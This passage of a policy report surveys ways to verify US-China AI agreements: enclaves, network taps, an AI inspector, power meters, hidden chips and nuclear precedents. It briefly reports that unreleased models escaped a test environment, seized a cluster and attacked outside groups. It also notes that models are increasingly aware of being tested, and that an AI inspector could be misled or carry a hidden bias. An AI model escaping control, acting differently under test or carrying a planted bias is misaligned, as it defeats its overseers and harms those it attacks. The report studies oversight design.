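5. The inspector checks the signature against the certificate, and the fingerprint against the program that both sides have read.
6. The laboratory makes the same check, and only then releases the keys that unlock its records inside the enclave.

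The report covers only what happened in the enclave, so the inspector still has to match reports to chips and ask about any chip that didn't send one.

An enclave's reports are reliable only if its signing key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could sign reports for programs that never ran. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial enclaves. A cloud company's customers can accept this risk because the company guards the building and has little reason to attack its own hardware. Under an international agreement, the state with a motive to cheat would own the building and have the chips for years. A rival would also have to trust the company that made the chips.

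Enclaves are already sold in AI chips, so they are much closer to ready than the other tools. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. First, engineers would have to produce designs for secure start-up and tamper-proofing that are openly published and heavily vetted, persuade chipmakers to adopt them, and find a way to check that a finished chip matches its design. Governments might then have to replace the insecure chips they already own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding a separate secure processor beside each existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 it estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

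### Network taps and recomputation

Recomputation avoids the need to trust the laboratory's chips by taking its evidence from the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device fingerprints the data passing through and sends only the fingerprints to the inspector. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the laboratory a copy of that signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Each side supplies the parts it relies on and monitors the other's, so they do not both have to trust any processor in the device.

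The laboratory stores the original data. Later the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the laboratory sends the matching records to a trusted cluster for recomputation. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one in a thousand of a laboratory's records is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so sampling is far more practical than proving everything.

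Cankaya and colleagues designed the device mainly for data centres that serve models to customers. It covers only traffic in and out of the building, and they are still working on separate taps for the links between chips. A laboratory could therefore still train a forbidden model inside, but would have trouble getting it out. Inspectors would also have to watch the building to make sure it has no other link to the outside. The design still needs testing. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little for a component of an arms-control system.

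A more awkward problem is that repeating an AI computation often gives a different answer. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order a chip uses depends partly on how many customers' requests it is handling together. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model given the same input 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs. Because honest work can give different results when repeated, an inspector has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance.

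Karvonen and colleagues narrow the tolerance by having both sides use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match exactly, and the rest usually have only two or three candidates. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost without error that a compressed copy had replaced the model. The laboratory does no extra computing, and the inspector's re-run is faster than the original because a model can process a finished answer all at once.

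Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that tolerance for small differences between runs may be mostly unnecessary. Standard software on Nvidia chips gave results identical to the last bit as long as the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. Most of these rarely change, so the laboratory would have to record only one extra number each time the model ran. The exception was a type of operation, seldom used by modern software, that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of output from four kinds of Nvidia chip. An inspecting state might therefore be able to check work without owning the same chips as its rival.

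These experiments involve running a model, but the declared run trains one. An inspector can check training by starting from a saved copy of the model, repeating some steps and comparing the result with the next saved copy. Xia and colleagues class this method as low in overhead, with a statistical rather than cryptographic guarantee. They also cite earlier work that controlled hardware variation to make repeated computations match.

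Two pilots are trying parts of this on real machines. Amodo is combining network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the verification tools. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is probably more informative than a demonstration by the tools' developers, because an inspected state would also attack the tools. Both pilots are far smaller than the declared run, which needs 100,000 chips.

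*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a cruder use of the network that reveals even less. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips, for example by allowing 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text to and from customers but is too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. This would suit only a data centre whose owner has promised to serve models and not train them.

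### An AI inspector

Checking compliance with some rules takes judgement. If a treaty banned certain kinds of AI research, a trusted cluster could confirm that the declared code ran, but somebody would still have to read the code to decide whether it was banned. A human expert would remember what they read and could reveal it.

Cryptography alone cannot always protect a secret during a check. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied checks that rely on an outside source, such as a physician or a laboratory test. Suppose a company claims that its secret molecule passes every safety test. Anyone who wants to repeat a test must submit the molecule, so the company would have to reveal it. The researchers proved that for some checks of this kind, any protocol that reliably catches false claims also lets the verifier learn the secret. If the source signs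 its answers, the company can instead prove in zero knowledge that it has a signed pass for every test. This removes the limit, but the source still sees the secret.

An AI model could do the inspection. Both governments would agree on the model and a list of yes-or-no questions, and load the model onto a sealed machine with no outside connection. The inspected state would supply its code and records, which the model would read to answer the questions. Both governments would check that nothing but the answers had left the machine, and the inspected state would have it wiped. Twenty such answers can reveal at most 20 bits, while the weights of a large model run to trillions of bits.

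One way to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped is to fill all of it with random data and then read the data back. If every bit returns, the memory can't be holding anything else, provided the machine has no hidden extra memory. Destroying the machine would be simpler, but Amodo lists memory wipes and proof of secure erasure among the technologies it thinks some schemes will need.

An AI inspector's verdict may not be trustworthy. The inspected state writes the material the model reads, so it can look for wording that misleads the model. Whoever trained the model may also have given it a hidden bias, and a yes-or-no verdict gives the side it goes against little to examine. Security flaws in the enclave or trusted cluster that runs the model could also compromise the verdict.

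*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raised the idea of a mutually trusted AI evaluator in 2024 and noted that it would require favourable progress in AI. Models have since become much better at reading code, which is part of the progress needed, but getting two rivals to trust the same model is still only an idea.

### Power meters

A meter on the power cable is the least intrusive of the five tools. It touches no code, and a single energy reading reveals almost nothing about a model, although, as Daley warned, a long series of totals can give away a laboratory's schedule. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a meter could rule out if the operator were actively trying to deceive it. They express the answer as a ratio:

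β = most hidden computation that fits the energy reading ÷ most computation the machine could do in that time, in the number format it declared

A ratio of 0 would mean that the reading rules out any hidden work, and a ratio of 1 would mean that there could be as much hidden work as the whole machine can do. The ratio can exceed 1 because a chip performs more operations per second in some number formats than in others.

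The room exists because the inspector has to work backwards from energy to operations:

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The meter measures only the left side. On the Nvidia A100 chip that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the type of computation, so very different amounts of work can produce the same reading. Even if the inspector has confirmed the number format of the declared work, the cautious upper limit on the ratio is 1.16, which assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. In an experiment they reached a ratio of at least 0.41, so the true worst case for this chip lies between the two.

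The limit falls to a ratio of 0.34 if the inspector can re-run the declared work, measure its energy use, and knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. No inspector can yet measure that speed reliably, and without it the limit stays at about 1. The lowest limit, 0.059, also requires the hidden work to resemble one of two realistic AI workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and the chip's overhead to stay within a narrower range.

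At full speed, the 100,000 chips could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If the ratios for one chip applied to the whole cluster, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim, a ratio of 1.16 would allow a hidden run of 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, almost three times the threshold of 10²⁶. A ratio of 0.41 would allow a run just over the threshold. A ratio of 0.059 would allow only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so a cheat would need more than six months to reach the threshold.

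Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the missing clock speed. But they cite research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. A better sensor could therefore expose the secrets that a power meter was meant to protect, unless a trusted cluster processed the sensor's signal and released only the clock speed.

### Putting the tools together

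Baker and colleagues arrange the available methods in six layers, three technical and three that depend on people. The technical layers are security features inside the chips, network taps, and physical sensors, such as power meters, backed by re-running declared work. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any layer could verify compliance alone, so using several would provide redundancy. If three layers each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it one time in eight.

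The taps and sensors are not fully independent, because both send their evidence to a trusted cluster. Anyone who corrupted the cluster could defeat both. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round all three technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, and governments have used both. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. These methods also protect secrets less well. Baker and colleagues propose keeping whistleblowers' reports narrow and out of public view, which helps, but the inspected state must still trust whoever receives them to be discreet.

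| Tool | Assurance | Exposure | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Very strong for the exact claim proved; says nothing about other work | Weights and data stay hidden; the training procedure usually does not | Works for running mid-sized models and fine-tuning small ones; far too slow for every step of a frontier training run |
| Confidential computing | Strong if nobody has tampered with the chip; weak against a state that holds the hardware | Only the output of the agreed program, if the enclave holds | On sale and in commercial use; not secure enough for rival states |
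| Network taps with recomputation | Strong for sampled records of running a model; less developed for training | Fingerprints go to the inspector; sampled records go to the trusted cluster | Pilots on racks of chips; the gateway design needs testing |
| AI inspector | Could judge questions that need expertise; unknown resistance to deception | A few bits per inspection, if the machine is secure and the wipe works | Idea, with some components in development |
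| Power meters | Weak alone; useful as a limit on hidden work alongside recomputation | Very little from one reading; more from a long series or richer sensors | Meters exist; the limits come from tests on one chip model |

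## Which agreements need confidentiality tools, and what would those tools leave unverified?

Governments could agree to do other things besides declare training runs. A hotline requires hardly any inspection, while a rule on training methods requires a person or program to read a laboratory's code. The leak-proof device from the thought experiment, which can check any claim about declared computation, would therefore help some agreements much more than others.

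### Six possible agreements

With an incident hotline, each government warns the other when an AI system has done something dangerous. Each decides how much to disclose, and neither has to give the other access to its data centres. That may be one reason Washington and Beijing could agree on a safety channel in September 2026, when most confidentiality tools were still prototypes. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify exchanges of knowledge about AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate the chance of misuse.

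The leak-proof device could still help if one side doubted a warning. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations. If a Chinese hospital had been among the victims, the Chinese government would have wanted to know whether anybody had ordered the attack. With the device, OpenAI could have shown, without handing over its logs, that they contained no such order. A system that automatically detected emergencies inside the other side's data centres would be far more demanding than a hotline. Harack and colleagues consider such a system unverifiable today and think it might become verifiable after five years of serious effort.

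Inspectors could verify a halt on large training runs with fairly crude methods. If the chips are off, inspectors only have to confirm that they stay off, and inspecting an idle data centre would reveal few secrets. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point.

Governments would rather keep the chips that run existing models switched on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would allow this. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants superintelligence delayed until researchers can make it safe. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company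 DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored building.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish running a model from training one. Slow links between groups of chips would help them do this without exposing any code. Perfect confidentiality tools would make such a halt less restrictive, because a data centre could do a wider range of permitted work in private, but whether a halt can be verified at all probably doesn't depend on them.

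A cap on the computation in each run is harder to check, because large runs stay legal up to the limit. The example cluster of 100,000 chips takes 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations but only seven hours to perform 10²⁴. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ during those 29 days, an inspector would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the cluster's work and know which jobs contributed to the same model. Without confidentiality tools, somebody from the other side would have to read most of the records, which perfect tools would make unnecessary.

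Suppose instead that an agreement requires models to pass certain safety tests before release. Chinese companies have usually published their models' weights, so an American laboratory can download a model and test it without asking anybody, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. China can't do the same with an American model that customers reach only through the company's servers. It could buy an account, but Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise the tester and fake the results. They also warn that testing public products reveals nothing about models in private use.

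Testing before release therefore needs the developer's cooperation. The inspector has to know that the tested model is the one customers will get, and both the weights and the test questions have to stay secret. Perfect tools would solve these problems, but they would not improve the questions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the verification survey by Scher and Thiergart concludes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

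Verifying rules on training data or methods would expose the most confidential information. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check compliance, from lie detectors to software that monitors researchers' screens. For declared laboratories, Scher prefers an AI inspector to human auditors, who could start today but would learn the laboratory's methods. Techniques for checking training data are less developed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts the origin of training data among the things inspectors could verify now or soon, but Scher thinks techniques for proving which data trained a model need further research.

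Even perfect review would miss research done elsewhere. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size, and relies more on information from people. Perhaps only tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so inspectors could interview many of them and governments could reward those who report violations. Scher suggests copying the US financial regulator's whistleblower scheme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

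Limits on AI in weapons are hard to verify for both technical and political reasons. Harack and colleagues consider their verifiability very limited today and still limited after five years of effort. A small model may be enough for a weapon, so a cap on large training runs would not catch it. The leak-proof device could confirm what software a declared drone was running during an inspection, but the army could install something else the next day. Defence ministries would also have to allow the device into their weapons.

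| Agreement | What somebody must check | What is possible without confidentiality tools | What perfect tools would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Whether a warning is true | Each side decides what to disclose | Evidence to support a doubtful warning |
| Halt on large training runs | That no chips are training a large model | Switching chips off, or placing inspectors in the building | More private use of the chips during the halt |
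| Cap on each run | Almost all work on large clusters, and which jobs belong together | Very intrusive inspection | A great deal |
| Safety tests before release | That the tested model is the released one, and how it scored | Testing published models after release | Private testing before release, but no better tests |
| Rules on training data or methods | The content of code and data | Resident auditors, interviews, whistleblowers | A great deal at declared sites; very little against small secret ones |
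| Limits on AI in weapons | Software inside weapons, over time | Very little | Some help during an inspection |

### Inspectors instead of inventions

The table assumes that governments choose between the tools and the inspection they would accept today. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology if governments are willing to grant it. In 2024, they judged that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of research.

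Locating chips is their clearest example. Engineers could design a chip that proves roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world, but the chip would need a signing key that not even a state could extract. Inspectors could instead count the chips in person and set up cameras to check that none leave the building. MIRI notes that such inspections could start almost immediately but would need a tighter, more detailed agreement.

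*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, extends this argument to the whole laboratory. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most of these companies already record what their employees do, so the inspectors could use the existing systems and have AI agents search the records for violations. They could start by checking whether any of the jobs using the most computing involved AI systems designing better AI systems. The article argues that privacy-preserving tools would be helpful but are not a prerequisite.

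Such access would reveal most of what a laboratory wants to hide, but AI Frontiers argues that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change jobs and publish their research, spies can bribe or coerce them, and a state can break into a company's network. On this view, a country that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival, so granting access would do little additional harm.

This is partly true, but stealing a secret takes time and effort and often yields only part of it, while an inspector with access to the code could legally read all of it every day. The US government is also trying to make theft harder. A president who had just tightened chip exports and laboratory security to preserve a lead that the Institute for Progress estimates at about eight months would have trouble explaining why Chinese officials could now read the code. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt,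 list the leaking of sensitive information among the risks of the treaty they propose.

AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors once counted each other's warheads by hand. This is closer to counting chips than to reading a laboratory's work logs, because counting a warhead doesn't teach anyone how to build one, but the logs could teach a competent engineer how to train a model.

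A government that wants an agreement badly enough can admit inspectors instead of relying on confidentiality tools. Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that such governments are uncommon, and that many refuse inspections even when they would like the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* expects that methods which let permitted work continue without a shutdown would lower the cost of monitoring and so raise political will, which means an agreement would need less willingness from governments to begin with.

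Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. They expect that making rules on data centres verifiable would take a few years of work, and one scheme they describe for this has two main parts. Engineers would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and the states would build a larger version of a trusted cluster, a shared data centre that both had verified, where they could run privacy-preserving computations on each other's records. The scheme therefore relies on confidentiality tools, but engineers could build them from known components.

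Harack and colleagues rate data-centre rules as unverifiable today, while AI Frontiers considers a slowdown already verifiable. They disagree more about what governments would tolerate than about engineering. Harack and colleagues want a system that protects even military and intelligence secrets, while AI Frontiers assumes that fear of advanced AI will persuade both governments to open up their companies. The five-year forecast rests on expert judgement rather than a trial, and its many authors include Scher and Katzke, so it is not fully independent of the other work in this debate.

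### Pacing or pausing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a definition. Under it, governments would decide which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. AI progress under this kind of pacing might still be faster than it is now.

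For such a rule to work between rivals, each side has to be able to check what the other uses its chips for. Suppose one laboratory uses 1,000 chips to make a model better at AI research, and another uses 1,000 to make a model harder to misuse. It would be very hard to tell the two apart by measuring power use. If negotiators have no other way to distinguish them, they have to forbid both or allow both. The Institute for Progress thinks that a reliable agreement today would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, and warns that without better verification technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

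Some advocates of slowing down would begin with a pause anyway. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts a temporary pause on improving the best models first among its four options for the United States, because it is relatively simple to enforce. For example, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run models. More complicated rules, which achieve more if done well, would follow. The Institute for Progress worries that a blunt pause could delay new medicines and economic growth.

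The warning is sound for instruments, but human inspectors are a third possibility. AI Frontiers expects them to enforce fine distinctions, such as allowing training that makes a model more resistant to attack while forbidding training that makes it much more capable. Governments without finished tools would then have to choose between a blunt rule and a very intrusive one. The importance of confidentiality tools depends a good deal on the agreement sought, because cruder methods are enough for a complete halt but not for carefully targeted limits.

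Better tools may not make every targeted rule checkable either. The Institute for Progress suggests testing verification methods on a series of mock agreements. An easy one permits running models but not the initial stage of training. A harder one forbids using models for dangerous virology. The hardest permits reinforcement learning, a kind of training, only if it is aimed at making the model safer. The institute admits that this rule may be impossible to verify in principle. The leak-proof device could confirm exactly what code ran, but the two governments would still have to agree on the code's purpose.

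### Hidden chips

The leak-proof device works only on computing that a state has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* examines how small a secret data centre would have to be to escape notice. Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mostly by their cooling equipment. In one open study, a program that classified these images found every data centre drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the study assumed that nobody was trying to hide a data centre.

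An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as the chips in the earlier example. If the chips again run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the sizes that *How to Catch a GPU* considers correspond to these training times:

| Chips at the site | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large plant, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
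| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 79 years |

Satellites therefore protect a cap of 10²⁶ reasonably well, because a violator would need either a conspicuous building or a lot of time. They do little to protect a cap of 10²⁴, which a violator could exceed in a month with a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking warehouse.

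Counting chips is a second check, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be more reliable than looking for buildings because few companies make the chips. The difficulty is accounting for chips that already exist. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work will leave about a million unexplained, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues add that producing more chips will not make the old ones harmless, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

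Confidentiality tools could help a little with hidden sites. Suppose American intelligence suspects a building on a Chinese military base. China might refuse a visit because of what else inspectors could see there, but accept a sealed instrument that showed only whether the building contained more than a thousand AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever used that right. A less revealing inspection might be easier to demand and to accept, though it would help only if someone already suspected the right building.

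Research has concentrated on declared computing. *How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals and found that they focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones or controlling new ones. It doesn't conclude that funding should shift to finding hidden chips, because progress there may be harder. The Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to track foreign computing as they track nuclear material, and expects the agencies to play a large role in any deal made before the targeted tools are ready.

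### Work split across sites and countries

A cheater could also split a forbidden run among data centres that each appear to comply. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips apiece could together complete the 10²⁶-operation run in the same 29 days, if communication between them caused no delay. Each would record 5 × 10²⁴ operations, one twentieth of the cap. Engineers are getting better at this kind of distributed training, and Harack and colleagues assume as a precaution that it will soon lose almost no efficiency.

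If all twenty sites are declared, perfect tools could compare their records and show whether the sites had been training one model, without revealing anything about the model. But American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing in other countries, and a treaty between two governments gives inspectors no rights in a third. The host country would have to join the treaty, or at least let the inspectors in.

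Even with the host government's help, it may be unclear who cheated. A cloud company could blame its customer, and a government could claim that a company acted on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest making the host government responsible for detecting and reporting violations on its territory, so that a failure to report would count against it. They also suggest using export controls to keep AI chips in countries that cooperate.

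### Thresholds that go out of date

A limit on computation is useful only while a dangerous model needs at least that much. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The Institute for Progress thinks that efficiency may now be improving at least tenfold a year, which would shorten this to two years or less. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed to about a seventh.

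This makes cheating much harder to detect. In the table of hidden sites, a cheat needs 100,000 chips for a month to reach 10²⁶, but only 1,000 chips for a month to reach 10²⁴. A satellite would almost certainly notice the larger site and probably wouldn't notice the smaller one. Faster chips shrink the building further. Negotiators could keep lowering the cap, but that would bring more and more ordinary computing under inspection. Confidentiality tools would make the added inspection easier to accept at declared sites, but they wouldn't help inspectors find small hidden ones.

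Scher and colleagues propose slowing the decline by restricting research into better training methods. But experiments in this research often need only a handful of chips, so the restriction is harder to check than the cap it is meant to protect. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep AI below a given level of ability for ever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

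### Rules that miss the danger

Both governments could follow every rule and still end up with a dangerous system. Baker and colleagues stress that a technical rule, such as a maximum number of operations or a maximum score on a test, may not capture what the policy was meant to prevent. Published proposals for a ban on the largest training runs set the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues, who propose the lowest figure, chose a low limit because, they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

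Training computation is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. A developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it more time to reason about each problem, which a cap on training does not limit. Scher and colleagues regard this as an early sign that their approach could become less effective if governments wait.

Safety tests have a different flaw. They can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't rule one out, because a better question might have revealed it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that models are increasingly aware of being tested, and treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. A zero-knowledge proof would reliably confirm that a model scored below the limit, but not how it would behave after the test.

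Choosing better rules is a separate research problem for people who study AI risk, not for cryptographers. Baker and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds regularly as understanding improves, and setting them conservatively where they can't be set precisely. The Institute for Progress proposes that American and Chinese officials use their new dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, while they discuss which verification methods each would accept. They could start writing the guidelines without inspecting any data centres.

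## Did protecting secrets ever unlock an arms-control agreement?

People who want more verification research often cite nuclear arms control as proof that better tools lead to agreements. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, host Tristan Harris credits technology with much of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. His guest, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, cites the seismic network that detects underground nuclear tests and the X-ray scanner that inspectors used under the INF Treaty. The scanner solved a problem, but Soviet leaders had already become much less worried about what inspectors might see.

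Six other cases give the claim weaker support. In each, negotiators or scientists tried to protect secrets or to manage without intrusive access. Only one of the six, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a treaty in force with a method for protecting secrets, and that method consists mostly of procedures, such as covering equipment.

### The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hard part because seismometers could not always tell them from earthquakes. A conference of experts in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the experts left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when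 a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection.

The governments then argued for years about the number of visits. In August 1960, according to Time's *World test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev renewed the offer in a letter, this time proposing two or three. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the United States had already come down to between eight and ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

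Both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. A simple calculation supports this. The original American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 100 tremors and inspectors had chosen tremors at random, three visits would have found at least one test 14 per cent of the time, and seven visits 31 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Still, it is hard to see a technical reason to treat seven visits as adequate and three as worthless.

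Khrushchev worried that inspectors would learn secrets that had little to do with nuclear tests. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also had reason to suspect spying, because Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and President Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that Soviet leaders feared openness would make their own citizens doubt the system.

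Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, and thought the two sides could also find an arrangement for tremors near sensitive defence installations. They also discussed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, nicknamed black boxes, which would have recorded tremors on Soviet soil without any foreigners living there. Khrushchev offered three, and agreed to move two of them after Kennedy objected that all three were outside the main earthquake zones. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes ten meetings in January 1963, during which the Soviet side handed over a list of its 73 permanent seismic stations. Moscow ended those talks on 31 January. The black boxes might have reduced the number of suspicious tremors, but inspectors would still have had to visit some of the rest.

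On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The American and British negotiators did not argue and settled for a ban that needed no inspectors, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October, according to the Office of the Historian. Underground testing then became routine.

Soviet secrecy and American military opposition may each have been enough to prevent a full test ban, in which case neither was the binding constraint. The governments banned exactly the tests they could monitor from outside, and a leak-proof inspection would have answered Khrushchev's objection. But the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing however good the inspections were. In April 1963 they argued that only energetic testing in all environments could give the United States superiority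 in nuclear weapons. According to Burr and Montford, the Chiefs could have defeated a treaty by testifying against it in the Senate, and they accepted the limited one only after the White House met their conditions on further testing.

### The comprehensive test ban

Scientists kept working on how to detect underground nuclear tests after politicians had set the problem aside. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement, but warns that the work on AI cannot take two decades and has no established arms-control institutions to host it.

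In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Egel and Vaynman write that such joint experiments led both governments to new conclusions about what their instruments could do. Two years later both ratified a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons.

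This experiment is one of the better examples of technical work helping to bring about an agreement. However, it could take place only after Soviet leaders admitted American scientists to a nuclear test site. Egel and Vaynman date the change in Soviet attitudes toward secrecy to the mid-1980s. The experiment was therefore partly a result of that political change, and nobody can say how much it contributed to the agreement.

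The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Its monitoring network has about 300 stations worldwide, and Fist notes that no signatory has tested a nuclear weapon since. Yet the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first, including the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. Until then, no member can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty.

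A seismic station reveals little apart from tremors, so fear of exposing secrets is unlikely to explain most of this delay. The network dealt with secrecy much as satellites did for SALT I, by making most visits unnecessary. Fist's example shows that good monitoring can support restraint even without a treaty in force, but better monitoring was not enough to get the remaining governments to ratify.

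### Plutonium behind an information barrier

In the 1990s Russia and the United States wanted to show that plutonium and uranium removed from their weapons programmes would never return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could have checked this, but some of the material was still in the form of weapon parts, whose shape and composition were secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also barred the two governments from helping other countries build nuclear weapons, so they could not let the agency's staff learn how the parts were made.

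The three parties worked on the problem from 1996 to 2002. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains that they first looked for an instrument incapable of picking up anything secret, and found none. They decided instead to let an instrument make secret measurements behind an information barrier, equipment that shows the inspector only a yes or no. The check would have gone like this:

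1. The inspector watches a closed container enter the measuring system.
2. A gamma-ray detector establishes that the container holds plutonium and measures the ratio of two of its isotopes. Weapons-grade material had to have at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
3. A neutron counter, combined with the gamma-ray reading, gives the mass of the plutonium.
4. The equipment compares each result with a threshold that is not secret, and displays "pass" or "fail".

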